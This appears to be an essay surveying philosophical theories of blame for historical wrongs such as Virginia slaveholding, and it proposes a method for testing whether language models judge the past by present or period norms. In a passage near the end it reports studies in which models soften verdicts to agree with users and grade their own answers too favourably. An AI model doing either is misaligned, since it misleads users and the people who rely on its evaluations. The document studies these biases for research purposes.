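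The example is carefully built, and Virginia in 1780 differs from it in almost every way. Virginians did hear arguments against slavery. Henry looks like a textbook case of clear-eyed akrasia, since he kept people in slavery while admitting that he could not justify it. Yet Rosen's theory might excuse even him. Rosen counts people as ignorant if they know that an act is wrong but don't realise that they have most reason to avoid it. Henry would count as ignorant if he thought the inconvenience of living without slaves outweighed the wrong. His letter suggests that he did not think so, but it is hard to be sure from a letter. Rosen accepts this kind of doubt and concludes from it that nobody ever knows that anyone is blameworthy for anything. Readers who are confident that some slaveholders were to blame may take that as a reason to reject the theory.

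### Motivated ignorance and uncertainty

In 1994, before Rosen published his argument, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued against excusing whole cultures. According to Harman, she noticed that accepted wrongs often greatly benefited the people who committed them. Someone who benefits from a false moral belief may avoid information and reflection that would expose it. He may do this without noticing, and so never knowingly do wrong in Rosen's sense, but Moody-Adams thinks he can still be to blame.

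Planters had strong reasons not to look closely at slavery, and mocking the Quakers may have been a way of not listening to them. But a planter could have had this motive and still been ignorant for another reason. He might have learned as a small child that slavery was normal, and gone on believing it for the same reason he believed most other things. To blame a particular man on Moody-Adams's grounds, we would want evidence about him, for example that he heard an argument against slavery and brushed it aside.

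Harman also uses Alexander Guerrero's point about uncertainty. Suppose Alice thinks there is an even chance that a white powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. She doesn't know that it is cyanide, but her ignorance doesn't excuse her. So merely lacking a true belief is no excuse, though having a false one might be. A planter whom the Quakers had half convinced that slavery was wrong, but who kept people enslaved anyway, is in Alice's position.

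### Harman and Arpaly on honest mistakes

Harman goes further than Moody-Adams. She thinks many people reach terrible moral views without laziness or self-deception, because moral knowledge is hard to acquire. One of her examples is a man from a Mafia family who sincerely believes he owes outsiders nothing and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. Another is an American father in the 1950s who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughter's. If honest moral ignorance excused people, both men would be blameless, which Harman finds deeply implausible.

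On her own view, people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do. Someone who believes slavery is permissible already violates that obligation, however carefully he thought about it. She suggests that people are blameworthy for caring too little about what is morally significant, such as other people's suffering. She makes an exception for someone whose false moral belief comes from a blameless mistake about the facts.

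Rosen could reply that Harman assumes what he denies, since her main evidence is that the Mafia killer and the father seem blameworthy. Harman also claims that ordinary people who know the facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong, though she admits that this is controversial and doesn't defend it in the paper. Her claim is easier to believe about a slaveholder in Virginia in 1780 than about Rosen's ancient slaveholder.

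Arpaly's *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”* argues that even honest moral ignorance doesn't excuse wrongdoing, and the argument doesn't start from intuitions about wrongdoers. Arpaly agrees with Rosen that some false moral beliefs are honest mistakes, meaning that they don't come from culpable conduct, self-deception or other wishful thinking. Her example is the belief that masturbation is wrong. Kant thought masturbation was worse than suicide. Most people who believed it was wrong had nothing obvious to gain from the belief. They had learned it from others and never met anyone who doubted it.

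Arpaly bases her argument on Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is stealing from Jim's owner. Huck decides to turn Jim in but can't do it when the chance comes. Arpaly thinks he is responding to Jim's humanity, although he doesn't see that it gives him a moral reason, and that he deserves credit for this. She then compares moral ignorance with factual ignorance. A shopper who honestly doesn't know that the money for a trinket will go to terrorists isn't to blame for helping them, just as one who doesn't know that it will go to a good charity gets no credit for that. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huck's ignorance that he was doing right would cancel his credit. Since he deserves credit, Arpaly concludes that moral ignorance works differently and doesn't excuse the sincere Nazi or slaveholder.

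Some philosophers would reject Arpaly's view that Huck deserves credit. Michael Zimmerman, who shares Rosen's view of moral ignorance, even calls him blameworthy. One could also credit Huck and still excuse the slaveholder, by holding that moral ignorance can remove blame without removing credit. Arpaly's argument works well against people who, like Rosen, treat moral and factual ignorance alike, but it is less clear that it works against someone who makes a more modest claim.

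Arpaly thinks that an honest factual mistake excuses the person who makes it. She gives the example of a mother who discourages her daughter from studying abstract subjects because a reputable doctor has told her that it would damage the girl's reproductive organs. But people often cite factual beliefs that would not justify their conduct even if they were true, or that aren't their real reason. Solomon, another of her invented characters, grows up in a remote farming community without reading a book by a woman or discussing mathematics or philosophy with one. He may honestly believe that women are worse at abstract thought. If he then moves to a modern university, meets female professors and still believes it, he is prejudiced.

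Planters who told themselves that Black people felt less pain than white people were more like Solomon at the university, because they could see the people they were hurting. Even if the belief had been true, it wouldn't have justified slavery. So an honest factual mistake could at most excuse a planter for some of what he did, and this mistake was unlikely to be honest.

### Why people are lenient towards the dead

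Many people forgive grandparents who hit their children, which is puzzling if moral ignorance doesn't excuse anyone. Arpaly compares this with a vegan called Vera, who isn't angry with her friends for eating meat, even though she believes most of them know they shouldn't. Since Vera doesn't think they are ignorant, she must be lenient for some other reason.

Arpaly offers two explanations for why people can seem less blameworthy for what their era accepted, and doesn't choose between them. The first is that people may judge one another against what a typical person in the same position would do, much as baseball statisticians measure a player against an available replacement. On that account, a slaveholder of 1780 might really be less blameworthy than someone who did the same today. But it is hard to decide whom to compare him with, since he looks better beside other planters than beside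 Quakers. The second is that anger may depend on surprise. People expect to find slaveholders in 1780, so they feel little anger and mistake that for a judgement that nobody is to blame.

Levy's *Does Moral Ignorance Excuse?* considers what follows if slave traders such as Edward Colston knew that slavery was wrong. Perhaps they were worse people than we are, but if that is because we are richer or have better institutions, Levy thinks their bad luck tends to excuse them. Or perhaps they were no worse, in which case we would have done the same in their place and have no standing to blame them. Levy would still condemn what they did and take down their statues. But his argument about standing does not show that the traders were blameless, since the people they enslaved did have standing to blame them.

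*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* reports two experiments in which people judged acts set at times from the present day back to the Middle Ages. In the first, participants blamed people less the longer ago they had acted, and were less likely to say that their own moral standards applied. Both effects were weaker for very harmful acts such as sexual assault. The second experiment replicated and extended these findings. Participants' beliefs about what someone in the past could have known helped to explain how much they blamed the person and whether they applied their own standards. A preprint of the paper gives a more cautious account, in which believing the wrongdoer knew the act was wrong "partially explains" whether people applied their standards.

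The result for knowledge is roughly what we would expect if people reason like Fricker or Rosen. It fits less well with the idea that old wrongs merely stop making people angry, but knowledge is only a partial explanation, so fading anger may also contribute. The result for harm is harder to interpret. People may think that nobody could fail to know that sexual assault is wrong, or they may agree with Harman that some acts are blameworthy whatever the person believed.

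When participants say that their standards don't apply to a medieval person, they could mean that the act wasn't wrong then, or that it was wrong but the person couldn't have known. So the experiments do not show how many people are relativists about wrongness. They also measured what people think about blame, while Rosen and Harman are arguing about whether people are right to think it. What people think does matter to Temporal Moral Relativism, because it makes the fairness of judging the past depend on dominant opinion today. If most people now decline to apply their standards to the Middle Ages, the relativist's complaint that judging that period is unfair has more support than Archer and Matheson suppose.

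### The answers each theory predicts

We can compare the theories by applying them to two slaveholders in Virginia in 1780, a planter who saw nothing wrong with slavery and Henry, who thought it was wrong.

| Theory | Was the slaveholding wrong? | Is the planter who saw nothing wrong to blame? | Is Henry to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Moral Relativism | No, if planters' standards were dominant | No | No |
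| Williams's relativism of distance | No judgement, if 1780 is remote enough; otherwise yes | No judgement, if 1780 is remote enough | No judgement, if 1780 is remote enough |
| Fricker's relativism of blame | Yes | No, if his historical position kept him from seeing it | Yes |
| Rosen | Yes | No, unless his ignorance goes back to something he knew he shouldn't do | Yes, if he believed he had most reason to stop |
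| Moody-Adams | Yes | Yes, if he avoided finding out | Yes |
| Harman and Arpaly | Yes | Yes, unless an honest factual mistake explains what he did | Yes |
| Ideals Relativism | Yes | Either answer is possible | Either answer is possible |

Most of these theories agree that the slaveholding was wrong, so a chatbot that says so reveals little about how it judges the past. Its answers about blame are more informative, especially if it judges the two men differently. Ideals Relativism differs from the other theories on admiration. Someone who holds it could call the planter's conduct wrong and blameworthy and still admire him, as long as he embodied an ideal of his time that is close enough to one of ours.

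The pattern changes for acts that people condemned then and accept now. A Temporal Moral Relativist has to say that Huck did wrong when he helped Jim, because he violated the dominant standards of a slaveholding town. The others can say that he did right, but they may still disagree about whether he deserves credit or blame. Arpaly gives him credit, while Zimmerman blames him because he believed that he was doing wrong. Researchers who want to use these patterns to test language models therefore need to ask about the act and the person separately.

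A chatbot might answer that slavery was wrong but that the planter was less blameworthy than someone who enslaved people today. This position is coherent, though it can sound like an attempt to please everyone. It judges the act separately from the man, and anyone who thinks ignorance can be a partial excuse may hold it. Creighton held a similar view of the popes. The position also commits the chatbot to further answers, unlike a vague remark that the planter was "a man of his time". If the user adds that the planter had read the book that Pleasants sent to Henry and had found no answer to it, the chatbot should blame him more without changing its judgment of slavery.

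## How can a verdict by present norms be told from one by period norms?

A single answer about the Virginia planter can't show which norms a model used. If the model rates slaveholding in 1780 as wrong, but less wrong than slaveholding today, it may have given some weight to what planters thought. It may also judge anyone long dead more leniently, or soften all its harsh verdicts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs several acts on which past and present opinion disagree in different ways, and has to ask about each act many times. Researchers have already built most parts of such a test for other purposes, such as surveying models or measuring how well schoolchildren understand people in the past.

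### Choosing the acts

A divergent item is a test question about an act on which the present norm and the period norm disagree. A question about slaveholding in 1780 is one, if the period norm is taken from planters. In most examples that come to mind, people accepted the act then and condemn it now. If a test contains only such examples, a model that judges by period norms looks the same as one that is merely forgiving, since both give milder verdicts than present norms would.

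The test therefore needs reversed items, which are divergent items where people condemned the act then and accept it now. For example, the medieval Church condemned lending at interest in 1250, but most people accept it today. A model that draws on period norms should judge the lender more harshly than people do today, and leniency alone would not explain a harsher verdict. The test also needs control items on which both norms agree, such as killing a guest for his money.

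Choosing items from memory invites bias, since researchers tend to think of cases that fit their expectations. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) chose questions more systematically in *Time Machine Experiments*. They were studying whether people change their minds about the morals of the past after talking to a model trained on pre-1930 text, so they needed moral questions that made sense in both 1930 and the present. One source was the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. They measured how far agreement with each question had moved between its first and latest appearances, ranked the topics by how much opinion had shifted, and took the question with the largest shift from each. They added about 420 other candidate wordings, many from old Gallup polls, screened the combined set down to 41 usable questions, and used twelve.

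Their screening rules would also suit a test of moral anachronism. They dropped questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers reflects medical research and not morals. They also reworded questions that people in only one of the two eras would understand. A 1936 poll asked about "the birth control movement", which few people today would recognise, so the new version asked about married couples limiting the number of their children. A question about lending at interest would need similar rewording, because a reader today may picture a bank. It could instead say that a man lent his neighbour ten marks for a year and took back eleven.

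### Documenting what people thought

No opinion polls exist for 1780 or 1250, so a researcher has to work from letters, petitions, sermons and court records, and say whose opinion each source expresses. Patrick Henry's letter is poor evidence that planters approved of slavery, because he thought it was unacceptable. That evidence would have to come from other planters, preferably several. Two readers should independently turn the sources into numbers before anyone has seen the model's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose numbers that make the results look neat.

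The test built by Underwood and colleagues shows how much work this takes. They took nearly all the correct answers word for word from texts of the time. They selected digitised books at random and excluded well-known authors, whom models might simply quote. To include perspectives the selection had missed, they added books by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and works printed in English in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. For a tenth of the questions they collected more than one authentic answer, which helped them judge how much an acceptable answer could vary. A test of moral verdicts could also collect several answers per question and give planters' opinion as a range instead of a single number.

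Researchers need evidence for the present norm as well. Most Americans may accept lending at interest, but many Muslims hold that their religion forbids it, so the number depends on which present-day group the researcher means.

### Asking the questions

The researcher should ask in separate conversations how wrong the act was, how much the person was to blame, and what a named group of contemporaries thought of the act. A model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If it has just explained that most planters approved of slavery, it may soften its own verdict to match, and it may make the planters sound more troubled than they were if it has just condemned slavery.

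Blame needs its own question, because a mild answer to "Was he a bad man?" could reflect the planters' view of slavery or only a readiness to excuse the man. The question about opinion at the time tests the model's knowledge of the period. An attempt to judge by the norms of 1780 could still produce a verdict as severe as today's if the model has the false information that the planter's neighbours condemned slavery.

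Another useful check is whether the model's answer depends on the group named in the question. Underwood and colleagues tested this by shuffling the descriptions of who was supposed to be answering, so that each question came with the wrong one. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points depending on the type of question, which shows that it had been using the descriptions. In the planter's case, the researcher could replace "Virginia planters" with "Virginia Quakers" and see whether the reported opinion changes.

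Next, the researcher changes only the date, much as *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* did with human participants. If the planter lives in 2026, his contemporaries condemn slavery too, so a model that had been giving weight to period norms should now condemn him fully, while a model that softens every harsh verdict should answer as before. But changing the date often changes other facts. A Virginian could free enslaved people by private deed in 1783 but not in 1780, and slavery is now a crime. The question should therefore state the law, or the researcher should also compare years when the law was the same.

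Because models answer partly at random, each question needs many runs. Yakura and colleagues sampled every item 25 times. They asked for a one-word judgement, then put that word into a second request asking for the reason. The verdicts often repeated, but the reasons almost never did. On euthanasia and on hitting children, the verdicts were split between the two sides. An average would hide such a split. If a model rates an act −2 in half its answers and +1 in the other half, the average is −0.5, which matches none of its answers.

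Finally, the researcher repeats everything with reworded questions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), for example, puts each of 14 ethical dilemmas into four logically equivalent sentence forms that differ in their use of negation and conditionals. The researcher could ask in some runs whether the planter should have held people in slavery, and in others whether he should have refused to. It isn't clear how much difference rewording makes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their moral judgements between paraphrases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found four models' verdicts fairly robust to superficial changes but very sensitive to whose point of view the story took. None of these studies was about the past, so anyone testing historical verdicts would have to measure the effect again.

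### Calculating the weight on the present

With a number for each norm and for the model's average verdict, the researcher can estimate how much the model relies on the present:

v = w·n + (1 − w)·p

Here v is the model's verdict on the act, n is the present norm, p is the period norm, and w is the weight on the present. All the verdicts and norms use a scale from −2 (very wrong) to +2 (good). If w is 1, the model judges entirely by the present norm, and if w is 0, entirely by the period norm. Rearranging the formula gives the weight:

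w = (v − p) / (n − p)

The following example uses invented numbers and two invented models. One model weighs present norms against period norms, and the other is simply lenient.

| Act | Present norm (n) | Period norm (p) | Weighing model's verdict | Its w | Lenient model's verdict | Its w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholding, 1780 | −2 | +1 (planters) | −1.4 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Lending at interest, 1250 | +1 | −2 (churchmen) | +0.4 | 0.8 | +1 | 1 |
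| Killing a guest for money | −2 | −2 | −2 | undefined | −1.4 | undefined |

For the weighing model, slaveholding gives w = (−1.4 − 1) / (−2 − 1) = 0.8, and lending gives w = (0.4 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 0.8. The model rates the planter less harshly than people do today and the lender less favorably, and both differences are the size we would expect if it gave the period norm a weight of 0.2. It also rates killing the guest at −2, the only verdict the formula allows when both norms are −2.

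The lenient model gives the same verdict on slaveholding, so a researcher who had asked only about slavery would also have credited it with some use of period norms. But it approves of the medieval lender as fully as people do today. Present and period norms both rate killing a guest at −2, so no mixture of the two can produce the model's −1.4. The simplest explanation is blanket leniency, in which the model ignores period norms, starts from the present norm every time, and takes 0.6 off the severity of anything it condemns.

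Changing the date is another way to tell the two models apart. If the slaveholder and the lender live today, the weighing model's scores should change to −2 for slaveholding and +1 for lending, while the lenient model's should stay at −1.4 and +1. A third model, lenient only toward the dead, would give −1.4 for killing a guest in 1250 and −2 for the same crime in 2026, so the control item also needs more than one date.

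Leniency could also be a bonus added to every verdict, including favourable ones. A model that judged by the present norm and added 0.6 throughout would rate lending at +1.6, which gives a w of 1.2. A mixture can't have a weight above 1, so this result should make the researcher suspicious. The average of the two weights, 0.8 and 1.2, is the correct value of 1, because the bonus distorts the slavery and lending items by the same amount in opposite directions. Averaging doesn't correct the error for the lenient model in the table, whose two weights average 0.9, so reversed items can't replace controls.

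The estimates depend on accurate inputs. If planters mostly thought of slavery as a necessary evil and p is 0, a verdict of −1.4 gives a weight w of 0.7. If they thought it positively good and p is +2, w is 0.85. Errors in the verdict affect w more when the norms are close together. An error of 0.3 changes w by 0.1 when the norms are three points apart, but by 0.3 when they are one point apart. The formula also treats the step from −2 to −1 as equal to the step from 0 to +1, which may not be how a model uses the scale.

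A weight of 0.8 summarises the model's answers. Quite different processes could produce the same number, so it doesn't show that the model calculated an average. Two divergent items are also weak evidence that the model has a general habit. Ten or twenty with similar weights would be much stronger evidence.

### When the enslaved supply the period norm

The Portsmouth petitioners of 1779 belonged to the period as much as any planter did. If enslaved people supply the period norm for slaveholding, p becomes −2, the same as n. The formula then predicts a verdict of −2 whatever the weight, and calculating w would mean dividing by zero. Slaveholding in 1780 is then no longer a divergent item, so it can't be used to measure how much a model relies on present norms.

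No mixture of present opinion and the opinion of the enslaved could produce the weighing model's −1.4. The model may have given weight to planters' opinions, or it may have been lenient, and we would need the other items to tell which.

Using the planters' norm makes the item informative, but the result measures the model's weight on present norms relative to those of Virginia planters, so it would be misleading to report it as the weight on "the norms of 1780". Adding the enslaved to the formula as a third group wouldn't help, because their norm and the present one have the same value on this item. A model that condemns the planter because it sides with the people he enslaved would get the same score as one that condemns him because people today do. Asking for reasons might not distinguish the two models either, since the Portsmouth petitioners argued from natural rights, as many people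 still do.

### A questionnaire for schoolchildren

History teachers have a similar measurement problem. *Historical Perspective Taking* (Hartmann and Hasselhorn, 2008) presents a short questionnaire that tests whether pupils explain past people's choices by the circumstances of the time or by their own present-day knowledge and beliefs. The questionnaire describes Hannes, a twenty-year-old in Düsseldorf in 1930, whose father's shoe business is close to collapse. Hannes complains about weak politicians and wants a leader who knows what to do. Pupils read nine statements about whether he could vote for an anti-democratic party such as the Nazis, and rate from 0 to 3 how well each fits his situation.

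Three of the statements are present-oriented. One is that Hannes will refuse to vote for the Nazis because of "what they have done to Germany and the world", most of which they had not yet done. Three are contextual, such as the suggestion that he has little experience of democracy and probably doesn't see the danger. The other three concern his position as a businessman's son.

In German grammar schools, 170 tenth-graders completed the questionnaire. Pupils who accepted the contextual statements tended to reject the present-oriented ones. About a quarter did both firmly, and they had better history grades than the rest. Two-thirds leaned the same way less strongly, and a tenth leaned towards the present-oriented statements. Hartmann and Hasselhorn point out that their pupils all came from the top school track, that the story covers only one fairly recent period, and that ratings don't show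 how a pupil reasoned.

A good score does not show that a pupil, or a model, has avoided moral anachronism. Two of the three present-oriented statements depend on hindsight about the Nazis' crimes or the coming war, and someone can set hindsight aside while still judging by the same moral norms. The questionnaire also has no item on whether it would have been wrong to vote for the Nazis, so a pupil could get a perfect score and still think Hannes was fully to blame for his vote.

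A later test that covered slavery shows how hard it is to include moral judgments. Huijgen, van Boxtel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing elementary and secondary school students' ability to perform historical perspective taking*, gave 1,270 Dutch pupils the Hannes story and a new one. In the new story, Ben Simpson, formerly enslaved in Texas, tells a journalist how a plantation owner marched him there in chains and shot his mother when she could walk no further. The pupils rated how useful various statements were for describing relations between slaves and plantation owners. One present-oriented statement was "Slaves are also people", followed by the conclusion that the owner should treat them right. A contextual statement was that owners were harsh in order to increase their profits.

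The slavery version failed as a measure. Its internal consistency, a figure that approaches 1 when all the items measure the same thing, was 0.25, against 0.62 for the Hannes version. Present-oriented and contextual answers also formed two separate dimensions instead of opposite ends of one. Huijgen and colleagues suggest that pupils may have known too little about slavery, or that having to evaluate a historical source as well confused them. Another possible reason is that a pupil can consistently believe both that the owner committed a terrible crime and that he did it for profit. It is also odd to count "Slaves are also people" as a present-day idea, since enslaved people were saying much the same to legislatures in 1779.

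Even the Hannes version can fail to detect reasoning from the present. *Toward Historical Perspective Taking* reports on 36 pupils aged 15 and 16 who thought aloud while they filled it in. Six reasoned from the present, but five of those six still scored at least 3 out of 4, which counts as good. One girl who scored above 3.5 argued that Hannes would not vote for the Nazis because "Hitler murdered thousands of people". Another pupil admitted that she didn't know the circumstances of the German Empire and reached the right answer by imagining what she herself would want.

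To adapt the questionnaire for language models, researchers would first need new stories, because the original and its scoring categories are freely available online and a model may have learned the expected answers. Underwood and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by removing obscure names from passages in their source books and asking four models to fill them in. The models got none of 240 right.

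The statements would have to test for norms rather than hindsight. For the planter, a present-oriented statement might be that he will feel ashamed at dinner because his neighbours disapprove of slaveholding. A contextual one might be that he expects them to laugh at him if he frees anyone. A third might be that he has heard the Quakers' argument and can't answer it, so that researchers don't count every moral doubt as anachronistic. Each statement would need a named group and a period source to support it, and the test would also need reversed items. Given what happened with the slavery version, researchers should score present-oriented and contextual answers separately. They should also ask the model for its own verdict in a separate conversation.

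The statistics also need rethinking, because the school studies measured consistency across hundreds of pupils, and a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a thousand respondents. Researchers would have to compare many models or check whether one model's answers agree across stories.

### What else could produce the same numbers

Models often avoid taking a position. When Yakura and colleagues put their twelve items to GPT-5.5, 94 of its 300 answers commented on the question without taking a side. The researchers therefore allowed the model only a positive or a negative verdict. This produces usable data, but it makes the model state opinions that an ordinary user might never see.

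Counting refusals as neutral would be much worse. Suppose a model judges slaveholding entirely by the present norm, at −2, but refuses to answer as often as GPT-5.5 did. If each refusal counts as 0, its average verdict is about −1.37 and the formula gives a weight of 0.79. On lending, the same model would get a weight of about 0.9. If it never refuses to condemn killing a guest, its result on that control item will look normal. A researcher would conclude that the model gives some weight to period norms, when it only declined to answer about a third of the time. Researchers therefore need to report refusals separately for each item and date.

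A model can also add "by the standards of the time" to an answer without applying those standards. Reversed items are a good way to catch this. Thirteenth-century churchmen judged the moneylender more harshly than people do today, so a model that uses the phrase to excuse him has not applied their standards. The researcher can also ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whose standards the phrase refers to. If someone is grading the answers, the researcher can delete the phrase from a copy and see whether the grade changes.

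Agreement with the user is harder to rule out. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models tended to soften or withhold negative judgements of people's conduct when replying to users, compared with when they evaluated it independently. Those users were mostly asking about their own behaviour, so the effect may be weaker for a stranger who died two centuries ago. But a user who introduces the planter as an ancestor could easily get a milder verdict, which would look like respect for the norms of 1780.

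The wording of the question can also affect the verdict. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models agreed with users considerably more when they made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when they wrote in the first person. So "I think he was just a man of his time" is a bad way to begin a test. It would also help to tell the planter's story from his side in some runs and from the side of someone he enslaved in others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that in about 45% of cases a model sided with the narrator in both versions of a story. Training the model on its own assessments of its moral arguments reduced how often swapping the answer options reversed its verdict, from 14.3% to 6.6%, but it still sided with narrators almost as often. A model that gives the same verdict under every rewording may therefore still be agreeing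 with whoever tells the story.

Researchers can measure a user's influence on a verdict by testing nudges in opposite directions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this with a task about whom to save, in which the user preferred the young in some trials and the old in others. It also tested ten phrasings of the same nudge on four models, and most of the differences between the two directions remained after rewording. In the planter's case, some runs could include the remark that people are too hard on men like him, and others the remark that people are too easy on them. If the first remark swayed a model's verdict but the second didn't, the model would seem to apply period norms whenever users were inclined to defend the past.

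The wording of a question may already contain a verdict. "Usury" condemns the lender and "murder" condemns the killer, so the test should say that he lent at interest or that he killed a guest for money. Yakura and colleagues allowed no explicitly moral words in their items. For example, a 1969 Gallup question asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage, and their version named only the act and left the model to judge it. Slavery is harder to describe neutrally because the word itself now carries condemnation. A researcher could write instead that the planter kept forty people whom the law forbade to leave, and sold some of their children. That avoids the word but adds details that "slaveholding" leaves out, and may well draw a harsher verdict. Probably no wording is neutral, so it makes sense to use several and report how far the verdicts differ.

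If the model answers in prose, somebody has to turn the prose into a number. A model given that job may favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about eight percent, so hiding the names would do little to prevent it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also favoured their own work when grading against a fixed list of criteria. On programming tasks, the bias was stronger when they recognised the work as theirs.

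Neither study dealt with moral verdicts, but the danger could be greater with them. A model that takes the present norm for granted may read its own vague answer as a clear condemnation of the planter. Underwood and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models as judges and say they would need to validate a different judge before testing Anthropic's products. In their study, reasoning models rejected their own poor answers in 71 to 84% of cases when shown authentic ones alongside, which suggests that giving a grader a source from the period may partly remedy the problem.

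The simplest precaution is to ask the model for a number on the scale, which avoids grading, although its verdict may differ from the one it would give in a paragraph. Where prose is necessary, people should grade a sample first. Before Yakura and colleagues let a model score their participants' answers, three people scored 60 trial answers by the same rules, and they never differed by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For verdicts on the planter, the graders should not know which date the question gave, because they may themselves be more lenient when the date is 1780.

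## How do current models assess people and events of the past?

No published study appears to have tested language models directly for presentist judgement by asking them to judge acts from several eras and comparing their verdicts with the documented norms of each era and of today. Researchers who study models' moral judgement tend to leave the date out. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, for example, found that most of the 22 models it tested shifted their preferences when the outcome, emotions or relationships in a dilemma changed, but it did not vary when the events took place. Researchers who study models and history mostly look for factual errors or political slant. They have measured what attitude a model conveys when it describes a famous person, how readily it rewrites an event on request, and how well it estimates what people used to think. This research bears only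 indirectly on the planter's case.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies. The researchers gave each model a neutral request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. In this example, Claude rated its own description as neutral. The researchers used this indirect method because answers to direct questionnaires change with the wording. They tested 19 models, each in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported.

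The names came from Pantheon, a database of historical figures drawn from Wikipedia. Just over half of the people were politicians or military personnel. Buyl and colleagues gave each person political labels from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They then compared the average ratings for each label.

The models' assessments varied with the language of the prompt. In English, French and Spanish, they assessed people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups relatively favorably. They assessed supporters of China more favorably in Chinese, free-market advocates more favorably in Arabic, and critics of the West more favorably in Russian.

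A model's region of origin had a similar effect. Western models were the most favourable to champions of human rights and equality. Models from Arab countries were less favourable to them and differed most from the rest, while Chinese models were especially unfavourable to China's critics. The gap widened when the prompt language matched the model's origin. Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. Among the people on whom they differed most, the American models gave higher ratings mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These differences are relative, so a Chinese model could rate a Soviet leader higher than an American model did and still describe him negatively.

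Models from the same country also disagreed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could add up because so many people use the models. The models tested date from late 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them, so the ranking of particular companies may well have changed. I would trust the general finding more than the ranking.

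### Whose present?

These results make the present norm harder to define. The estimate of how much weight a model gives to present norms depends on whose norms the researcher uses.

In an invented example on the −2 to +2 scale, Americans today rate the conduct of a 1930s Soviet leader at −2, people in China today rate it at −0.5, and Soviet officials of his own time rated it at +1. A Chinese model that judges entirely by China's present norm will rate it at −0.5. If a researcher uses the American norm, the weight on the present comes out as (−0.5 − 1) / (−2 − 1) = 0.5, and the researcher could easily mistake present Chinese opinion for a move halfway towards the Soviet norms of the 1930s. Using the Chinese norm gives the correct weight, which is 1.

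Buyl and colleagues did not investigate why the models differ, because most companies publish too little about how they build them. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and reports that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If judgments of historical people work the same way, a company could change a model's present norm from one version to the next without changing its pretraining data.

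The study is much less informative about distant eras. Buyl and colleagues left out anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, because they wanted people whose politics still mattered. They also ranked the remaining candidates with a popularity index designed to give recent figures a better chance. The date limits exclude Patrick Henry and even Cecil Rhodes, who died in 1902. Winston Churchill falls within them, but the researchers did not record what anyone's contemporaries thought of them. A low rating for Churchill therefore would not show whether a model had considered and rejected the opinions of 1943 or had never considered them.

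Someone could extend the study with fairly little work, since the ratings are public. A 1920s birth control campaigner whom many contemporaries condemned would make a reversed item, if the researcher could document who condemned her and for what.

Rating whole people would still be a problem, because a single rating of Churchill has to cover both the Bengal famine and the war against Hitler, and it mixes wrongness, blame and admiration. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, studied how models combine a person's acts. They had ten leading models choose which of two people was morally better, 29,134 times in all, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the kind of score that chess players get from their wins and losses. They rated 229 single acts this way, and 160 people described by two acts each. Adding up the ratings of the two acts explained 73%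 of the variation in the ratings of the people. Some of the rest was systematic, because extreme acts counted for more than addition would predict.

Applying this to Henry is a stretch, because a biography contains many more than two acts. But if a model treats slaveholding as an extreme wrong, slaveholding may outweigh more of his other conduct than one would expect from the model's separate ratings of each act. A researcher who asked only about famous people might then judge the model more presentist than a researcher who asked about individual acts would.

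### Slant in accurate summaries

Buyl and colleagues' method assumes that a plain description can carry an attitude. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found that even accurate summaries can carry enough attitude to affect readers. They had GPT-4o, in the role of a historian and teacher, summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to Ethnic Studies departments. In an experiment with 1,912 Americans, some read these summaries, some read Wikipedia's, and others read versions the researchers had deliberately slanted. All then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

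On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and those who read the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative ones 3.36. Relative to Wikipedia, GPT-4o therefore moved readers about half as far without being asked for a slant as it did when told to be liberal. The difference is small, and Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline. The experiment also measured readers' opinions about strikes now, not the model's judgements of the strikers of 1919. Still, it supports the worry that historians can't take all judgement out of a description, and extends that worry to chatbots.

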